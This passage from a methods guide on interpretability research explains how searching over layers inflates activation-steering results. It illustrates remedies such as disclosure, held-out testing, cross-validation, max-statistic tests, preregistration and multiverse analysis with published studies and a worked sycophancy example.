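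The negative averages are weaker evidence against introspection, because averaging over layers can hide an effect that exists at only one layer. A model that scored +4 at one of seven tested layers and −1 at the other six would average about −0.3.

Another problem with the 32B result is that the log-odds without steering were far apart, at −2.4 on the detection question and −8.9 on the factual ones. If steering pushes all answers towards zero, the factual questions have much further to move, so the score will be negative even if the model has some ability to detect injections. The factual questions moved by 3.55 on average, or 40% of the distance to zero, and the detection question moved by 0.72, or 30%. The 14B model is a fairer test because its two starting points were almost equal, and its score was only slightly below zero.

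*Introspection or entropy?* extends the work to 14 models, each tested at seven depths and five strengths. The average score was 0.013, with a 95% interval from −0.138 to 0.163, but this average combined large effects in opposite directions, from +4.14 in a 1.7B Qwen model to −2.83 in the 32B one. Sridharan also found that a question's starting log-odds largely predicted how far they moved, which supports Godet's original account of confusion.

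Sridharan then compared two conditions with more similar levels of noise. The model had to say whether it detected a thought about a named concept, such as oceans, when the injected concept was either that one or an unrelated one. No model said yes significantly more readily when the two matched. Vogel's side replied that Sridharan had left the steering on while the model answered, which adds noise that their own method avoids. The result also fits Lederman and Mahowald's conclusion that models can detect a disturbance without identifying its content. When the Qwen model they tested named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time.

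### What the argument about layers settled

The exchange established, about as well as it could without a dated plan, that Vogel's headline figure did not come from a search for the best layers. A much stronger range existed, and Vogel did not use it for the main result. The exchange also showed how much the choice of layers can matter even when chance plays little part, since Vogel's results for both ranges came from exact probabilities rather than sampled answers.

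Even an honest choice of layers could not show that a "yes" answer meant the model had detected the steering. Asking the control questions across layers helped identify where the detection rate was meaningless, but how well this worked depended on the questions. At the same layers, obvious factual questions suggested almost no bias toward "yes", while questions about another model revealed a great deal.

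The localisation task was better at separating detection from confusion, because the wrong answers received the same treatment as the right one, but it did not show what the model was detecting. One reader reran the task on Qwen2.5 14B and asked which sentence was the most abstract. The model picked the steered sentence 90.0% of the time, compared with 89.2% when asked about an injected thought. Godet's vectors came from pairs such as "dog" and "animal", so they may have made a sentence seem more abstract. When asked which sentence it preferred, the model picked the steered one only 4.6% of the time, so steering did not simply make it give that sentence's number whatever the question.

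Another reader left all five sentences unsteered and added typing errors to one. Qwen always picked that sentence as the one with the injected thought. When one sentence had typing errors and another was steered, it picked the misspelt one in 94% of cases and the steered one in 6%. The model may therefore be picking whichever sentence looks strangest, which is usually the steered one when the others are normal.

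## How to report a layer search and correct for it

Godet and Vogel could argue about layers 21 to 42 because Vogel had not written down the choice before running the experiment. A dated note would have settled that part of the dispute, but not Godet's complaint that the control questions covered only one setting. Most remedies for a layer search similarly fix only one problem, so researchers usually need to combine several.

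### What to disclose

Publishing the search is the cheapest remedy. Readers need to know:

- every layer, steering strength, token position and outcome measure that the researchers tried, including early trials they abandoned
- the rule that picked the winner, including any limit on side effects
- which examples built the vector, which chose the layer and which measured the effect, and whether these sets overlap
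- the effect at every layer and strength, with error bars
- when the researchers fixed the choice, and which results they had seen by then

A sweep already produces all of this, so disclosing it requires only an appendix or a data file. In the running example, readers could then lower the 12 points to account for luck and check whether layers 13 and 15 do nearly as well as layer 14.

Even when a paper lists the layers searched, readers have to trust that the list is complete. Researchers who don't correct for the search should at least say so. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) includes a reporting checklist for experiments that intervene on a model's internals. Under that checklist, anyone who scans many components should either correct for the number of comparisons or state that the confidence intervals are optimistic because they were computed after selection.

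Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, also ask interpretability researchers to say whether a claim is causal, list the assumptions behind it, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed. A steering paper might assume, for example, that its vector affects sycophancy and not a general tendency to say yes. Lin and Liu found no section on such assumptions in any of the ten papers they audited. They also report finding none in a further audit of 30 papers, but the coders for that audit worked from titles and abstracts, which are unlikely to show whether a paper has such a section.

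### Separate data for choosing and measuring

Experimenters can correct an inflated effect size by measuring the chosen layer on new data, as Raj did. In the running example, the experimenter would keep layer 14 and test it on 400 new questions, which would also cut the standard error from 5 points to 2.5.

The new questions must not be near-copies of the old ones. For their study of sign errors, Agarwal and colleagues used a generator to make new determinant problems and removed any that duplicated problems in earlier sets. The researchers must also not change the configuration after the test. If they see a poor result at layer 14 and try layer 15 on the same 400 questions, those questions become selection data.

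Sometimes there are only 100 questions. Splitting them in half would raise the standard error to about 7 points for both the choice and the measurement. Nested cross-validation uses the questions more efficiently:

1. Divide the 100 questions at random into five groups of 20.
2. Set one group aside, find the best layer on the other 80 questions, and record that layer's effect on the 20 set aside.
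3. Repeat this with each of the other four groups set aside.
4. Average the five recorded effects.

Cross-validation measures the effect on every question, but only in a round where that question was not used to choose the layer. If steering had no effect at any layer, the expected average would be zero instead of about 10 points. Cross-validation needs no new model runs if the vectors come from other data, because the sweep has already recorded the answer to every question at every layer. If the vectors come from the same questions, the experimenter has to rebuild them in each round. A common mistake is to choose the layer on all 100 questions and cross-validate only the later steps, which leaves the inflation in place.

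Cross-validation measures how well the procedure "sweep 80 questions and take the best layer" works, not how well layer 14 works. The rounds may choose different layers, so a paper should list the layer each one chose. Any two rounds share most of their selection questions, so the five results are not independent, and a confidence interval that treats them as five separate experiments may be too narrow.

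### Correcting for the number of layers

Researchers need a stricter test when they test for an effect on the same data they used to choose a layer. The Bonferroni correction multiplies the p-value by the number of layers searched. In the running example, which has 32 layers, it raises the p-value for layer 14 from about 0.0105 to about 0.34. It also widens the layer's 95% confidence interval from [2, 22] points to [−4, 28] points.

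Large effects easily remain significant after correction for the layer search. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect when a model lacks the information to answer a question. They searched up to 49 layers per model, so the corrected significance threshold was about 0.001. The weakest of their headline results had a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹³.

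Bonferroni is valid however the layers are correlated, but it is too strict when neighbouring layers share their luck. A max-statistic test takes the correlation into account. Suppose an experimenter steers at four layers and asks six questions, recording how much the probability of the sycophantic answer changes, in percentage points:

| Question | Layer 8 | Layer 14 | Layer 20 | Layer 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
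| 1 | 4 | 10 | 9 | −7 |
| 2 | −6 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 9 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| 4 | −8 | 7 | 4 | −6 |
| 5 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 3 | −2 | −3 | −9 |
| **Average** | **2** | **6** | **5** | **−1** |

Layer 14 wins with an average of 6. The test starts by supposing that steering does not favour sycophancy at any layer. In that case, a question that moved up by chance could just as easily have moved down, so reversing all the signs in its row gives a result that was equally likely. The test then has four steps:

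1. Toss a coin for each question, and on heads reverse the signs of its whole row.
2. Recalculate the four averages and keep only the largest.
3. Repeat for other combinations of coin tosses. Six questions allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations, few enough to try them all.
4. Count how often the largest average is at least 6, the value in the real data.

The experimenter flips whole rows because the same question produced all four numbers. This keeps the correlation between layers intact. The table shows five of the 64 combinations:

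| Questions reversed | Layer 8 | Layer 14 | Layer 20 | Layer 26 | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the real data) | 2 | 6 | 5 | −1 | **6** |
| 6 | 1 | 6.7 | 6 | 2 | **6.7** |
| 2 and 4 | 6.7 | 1 | 1.3 | −0.7 | **6.7** |
| 1, 4 and 6 | 2.3 | 1 | 1.7 | 6.3 | **6.3** |
| 1 and 3 | −2.3 | 0.3 | −0.7 | −1 | 0.3 |

Only the first four combinations reach 6, so the p-value is 4/64, or about 0.06. An experimenter who ignored the search would count only the two combinations in which layer 14 reaches 6 and get 2/64, or about 0.03, which looks significant. A Bonferroni correction would multiply this by four, giving about 0.13. The max-statistic test is less strict because layers 14 and 20 tend to rise together. Reversing question 6 brings both to 6 or more, but the test counts that combination only once.

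With 100 questions there are far too many combinations to try them all, so experimenters draw perhaps 10,000 at random. This takes seconds and needs no new model runs. If the 32 layers in the running example behaved like 8 independent ones, the max-statistic p-value would be about 0.08, compared with 0.34 with the Bonferroni correction.

The test can mislead if the experimenter overlooks any of three details. If the experimenter also searched over strengths, the maximum should be taken over every combination of layer and strength. If some layers are much noisier than others, the experimenter should divide each average by its standard error, or the noisiest layer will determine the significance threshold for all of them. The experimenter should also flip related questions together. Robbani's winning layers were no longer significant once the analysis accounted for questions about the same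 pair of groups.

A significant result shows only that steering works at some layer. Researchers still need fresh data to measure the size of the effect. To test whether the vector's meaning matters, they also need to repeat the same layer search for each null direction.

Neither correction covers an experimenter who keeps adding questions and stops when the result looks good. Asiaee addresses this with confidence intervals that remain valid however often the experimenter looks. For scores between 0 and 1, a simple 95% interval for a sample size n fixed in advance extends

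√(ln(2/0.05) / 2n)

on either side of the average, or about 0.03 for 2,000 tests. The simplest interval that allows repeated looks extends about 0.07. A more efficient version, which narrows when the scores vary little, extended only about 0.005 in an experiment on GPT-2 Small. The experiment restored 13 of the model's attention heads to their normal activations and measured how much of a disrupted behaviour returned. The efficient version needed 357 tests to establish that at least 95% returned, while the simple one had not done so after 2,000.

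### Writing the choice down before the test

Preregistration means writing down the layers, the analysis and the standard for success before anyone sees the test results. Agarwal and colleagues did this for each of their five models. They chose the layers on their discovery data, then saved a dated version of the plan, the chosen layers and the untouched test data in a code repository.

Each plan contained the same kinds of prediction, almost all with a numerical pass mark. For example, the researchers predicted that the wrong sign would overtake the correct one late in the network, and that steering would flip errors while a random direction of the same size would have no effect. For Phi-4, which had resisted steering on the discovery data, they predicted that steering would fail. There were 30 predictions, six for each of five models, but the researchers withdrew one pass mark for Gemma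 before measuring anything.

| Model | Confirmed | Missed | What missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 1 | 4 | Timing, the chosen layers' contributions, the sign direction, and removing several layers' contributions at once |
| Mistral Small 24B | 5 | 1 | Timing, on the calculus task |
| Phi-4 14B | 6 | 0 | |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6 | 0 | |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 5 | 1 | The sign direction, which had the opposite orientation at the chosen layer |
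| **Total** | **23** | **6** | |

The score of 23 out of 29 includes Llama's steering test, which Agarwal and colleagues added after freezing the plan and label exploratory. Without it, the score is 22 out of 28. The pass marks also differed between models. Steering had to flip only 5% of Gemma's determinant errors but 20% of Mistral's, although both models passed comfortably, at 27% and 57.5% respectively.

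Committing to layers in advance can lead to failed predictions, as it did with Gemma. According to the appendix that scores the predictions, the researchers committed to layers 55 and 58, but the test data later showed the strongest effects at layers 58 and 60. They still scored the layers they had chosen, and four predictions narrowly failed. One was that the wrong sign would peak at layer 55 or later in at least half the cases, but it did so in only 43% on one task and 40% on the other.

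The main text, however, lists layers 58 and 60 as the frozen pair. The discrepancy matters because Gemma's one confirmed prediction was about steering and rests on 18 flipped errors, the same number that steering at layers 58 and 60 flipped in the test data. If the researchers had actually frozen layers 55 and 58, the test data may have influenced the choice of layers for that success. They say the frozen files are in a public repository, so readers should be able to check which pair was frozen, which they could not do if the choice had gone unrecorded.

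A dated file in the researchers' own repository is weaker evidence than an outside registry. Kamiński and colleagues list when they committed each decision rule and when the first result appeared, and they say this record establishes "order, not independence". The gap was 12 minutes in one case and one minute in another, because the code was ready and only the rule remained to be written.

Preregistration takes little more than the time to write a precise plan. It prevents researchers from switching after the test to a layer that happened to score better, but it can't make steering work at a badly chosen layer. Researchers can still test other layers afterwards if they report those results separately.

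### Choosing layers by a score that ignores steering results

Another remedy is to rank the layers using only the activations that build the steering vector. Luck in the steering results then can't influence which layer wins. Hundia and colleagues rank layers by d′, which measures how well the vector separates examples of a behaviour from examples of its opposite. They project each activation onto the line through the two group averages, which gives it a single position. Then

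d′ = (distance between the two groups' average positions) / (typical spread within a group)

where the typical spread is the square root of the average of the two variances. If the averages lie at −1 and +1 and the spread is 0.65, d′ is about 3.1.

Across five behaviours and three models, they compared the full sweep of 110 runs with two shortcuts: steering only at the layer with the highest d′, and trying the top three. The table gives the median share of the best layer's improvement that each shortcut achieved:

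| Task and how they built the vector | Top layer, 5 runs | Top three, 15 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, at the answer letter | 83% | 97% |
| Free text, averaged over the answer | 89% | 100% |
| Free text, last token before the answer | 80% | 99% |
| Free text, last token of the answer | 33% | 90% |

The 89% and 100% apply only to free-text vectors averaged over the whole answer, and some of those cases did much worse. For survival instinct in Llama, steering at the best layer raised the behaviour score from 0.23 to 0.76, but the top three layers by d′ reached only 0.50. In multiple choice, steering Llama towards sycophancy at the top d′ layer lowered the rate from 86% to 82%. The comparison covers only layers 10 to 31, so it doesn't show whether d′ would find a good layer outside that range.

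Researchers using this method still choose the strength from steering results on validation data and, when they try three layers, choose the best layer the same way. They therefore need separate test data, which Hundia and colleagues used.

Other scores rank layers differently. *LayerNavigator* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduced the score that Le and Le used, which combines separation between the two groups with consistency across examples. *TopoSteer* instead takes the difference vector for each pair of examples and measures the total length of the shortest network of lines connecting them. After rescaling the activations, it favours layers where the differences are more spread out.

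These criteria can conflict. The *TopoSteer* paper proves that if the group averages stay the same while individual examples scatter more widely, the groups become harder to separate but the connecting network gets longer. In one test, which steered a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model towards conscientiousness at three layers, LayerNavigator selected layers 21 to 23 and a version of TopoSteer selected layers 33 to 35. The average probability of the conscientious answer was 52% with LayerNavigator's layers and 85% with TopoSteer's.

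The choice of score is therefore another researcher degree of freedom. The TopoSteer paper reports 10 wins, one tie and four losses against LayerNavigator when steering all the selected layers at once, but its results table shows that tally only for a variant that first scales every difference vector to the same length. The standard version has seven wins, one tie and seven losses. A researcher who tries d′, LayerNavigator and both versions of TopoSteer, then keeps whichever gives the best steering, is again selecting on the outcome. Researchers can avoid this by naming one score in advance.

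### When the choice of layer cannot explain the result

Researchers can sometimes show that no choice of layer would have changed their conclusion. Kamiński and colleagues did this for probes that judge, turn by turn, whether a conversation contains enough information to answer the user. They trained and tested the probes on separate groups of conversations. In four models, the probes ranked a random unanswerable turn above a random answerable one between 88.5% and 93.4% of the time at every layer after the embedding, so picking the best layer could have added at most 4.9 percentage points.

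Steering rarely works equally well at every layer, so this argument suits comparisons better than claims that steering works. For example, Sadeghi and Becker's comparison of steering and detection held at nearly every depth.

A layer search can also bias results against a study's conclusion. Kamiński and colleagues tested whether probes transfer to a new kind of unanswerable question. In one analysis, they used the layer where the probe scored best on the new data, which can only make transfer look better. One model's probe still scored only 0.67 on maths problems (guessing scores 0.5), compared with about 0.95 on average when they trained and tested on the same dataset. Layer selection can't explain such a low score. The same reasoning applies to a wide steering sweep that finds only a tiny effect.

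This defence covers only conclusions that a better layer would weaken. Kamiński and colleagues also asked whether models have separate representations for questions that nobody can answer and questions with missing information, and here the layer mattered. Adding two datasets changed the layer they used in three of six models. Transfer between maths problems and questions about a passage had ranged from 0.66 to 0.94, but at the new layers it ranged from 0.38 to 0.94. They concluded that their data don't settle the question.

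### Repeating the analysis under other defensible choices

A conclusion that holds at every layer may still depend on other choices, such as the prompt format or the outcome measure. A multiverse analysis repeats the study under all combinations of a set of defensible choices and reports how often the conclusion changes. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) did this for circuits, the parts of a network that researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour.

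Mahale tested GPT-2 Small on a standard task, completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. The preregistered grid varied seven choices, including the search method, the measure of success and the random seed, with all options taken from published code. One search method crashed every time, leaving 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short claim about its size and whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers.

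Two randomly chosen analyses gave different claims 73.2% of the time. The most common claim, made in 41.1% of analyses, placed the behaviour in early layers, and the next most common, made in 28.5%, placed it in late layers. Using the same measure of success throughout reduced disagreement only to 59.4%. Circuit size accounted for much of the remaining disagreement. When Mahale compared circuits of the same size and considered only the layers, the analyses disagreed 27.1% of the time. These results come from one small model and one task, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere.

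The calculation is easy to use for steering. If N analyses give several different conclusions, and n analyses give a particular one, the share of pairs that disagree is

1 − Σ n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1))

where the sum runs over the conclusions. Suppose a researcher combines two prompt formats, three outcome measures, two ways of building the vector and two selection rules, for 24 analyses. If 18 find that steering raises sycophancy and 6 don't, the main conclusion has 75% support, but 39% of pairs still disagree.

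Each analysis should repeat the whole layer search and test the selected layer on separate data. It makes little sense to treat all 32 layers as equally defensible choices, because nobody expects steering to work at all of them. The researcher also chooses which options to include in the grid and should justify that choice. The analyses use the same data, so even if 24 of them agree, they are not independent confirmations.

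### Taking the selection rule to a larger model

A researcher who chose layer 14 in a 32-layer model and then moves to an 80-layer one should reuse the selection rule, not the layer number or its relative depth. A rule such as "take the layer with the largest average effect on 100 selection questions" bases the choice on data from the new model.

Agarwal and colleagues followed this approach in models with 14 to 72 billion parameters. The same procedure picked layers 37 to 39 of 40 in Mistral, 75 and 78 of 80 in Qwen, and 77 and 79 of 80 in Llama for determinants. In Llama, a difference of two layers mattered. Removing the sign direction at layer 79 flipped 32 of 204 errors, while removing it at layer 77 with the same strength flipped only 6. Using Mistral's layer number, 37, in Llama would have put the intervention less than halfway through the model. A good rule for choosing layers doesn't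 guarantee that the intervention will have an effect, as the Phi-4 results show.

The rule for choosing layers has to be specific enough for someone else to run. Agarwal and colleagues had a person review the list of layers before the steering tests, which leaves some room for judgement. They also always steered exactly two layers. In Mistral, this left out layer 37, which contributed the most of the three selected layers.

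Rerunning a layer-selection rule on a second model is a new search, which inflates the selected layer's result again. If steering had no effect and the noise were independent, the best of 80 layers would show an average apparent gain of about 12 points on 100 questions, compared with 10 for the best of 32. The researcher can keep the searches the same size by testing 32 evenly spaced depths in both models, but each model still needs its own test data.

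### Cost, scarce data and exploration

Most of these steps require little computation compared with the sweep. In the running example, the sweep requires 32 × 100 = 3,200 steered answers. A frozen test on 400 new questions adds 400 steered answers and 400 unsteered ones, while disclosure, cross-validation and the max-statistic test add none.

Controls require the most answers. Running the same sweep on 20 random vectors takes another 64,000. This is manageable for two-choice questions, where each answer takes one pass through the model, but not for long free-text answers that a paid judge model has to score. Choosing the layer with a score such as d′, without looking at any steering results, reduces the number of answers needed because the random vectors then have to be tested only at that layer.

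Holding back data is a more serious problem when researchers can't write more questions or recruit more people, because setting aside half of a small dataset makes it easier to miss a real effect. Cross-validation reduces this loss, and a max-statistic test uses all the data. If there is still too little data to measure the chosen layer's effect precisely, researchers can report whether any layer worked without giving a precise effect size. Reusing the data that selected the layer would give a narrower interval, but it would be centered on an inflated estimate.

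These rules still let researchers try any layer for any reason, as long as they label the results as exploratory and test the interesting ones on new data. Agarwal and colleagues tried much higher strengths on Phi-4 after the standard ones had failed, and reported this as exploratory. Mahale presented the preregistered figures beside new ones that held circuit size fixed, and so could report that holding it fixed changed several of the preregistered results.

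### A methods paragraph for the running example

With invented results for the new tests, the methods paragraph for the sycophancy experiment might read:

> We built a difference-of-means vector at each of the model's 32 layers from 300 pairs of examples. We steered at each layer with a strength of 1, using 100 two-choice selection questions, and tried no other strengths, token positions or outcome measures. Our selection rule was to take the layer with the highest share of sycophantic answers. This was layer 14, with 62% compared with 50% without steering. Selection inflates this 12-point increase, and a max-statistic test over all 32 layers gave p = 0.08. The supplement gives the result at every layer. We then recorded the vector, layer, strength and analysis in a public registry before running the model on 400 new questions, none of which repeated or reworded an earlier one. On these questions,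 steering raised the share of sycophantic answers from 50% to 57%, a 7-point increase (95% interval 2 to 12). We also swept 20 random vectors of the same length over all 32 layers on the selection questions, then tested each at its best layer on the new questions. The largest increase was 5 points. We tested one model and only two-choice questions. For another model, we would rerun the selection rule on that model's own selection data instead of reusing layer 14.
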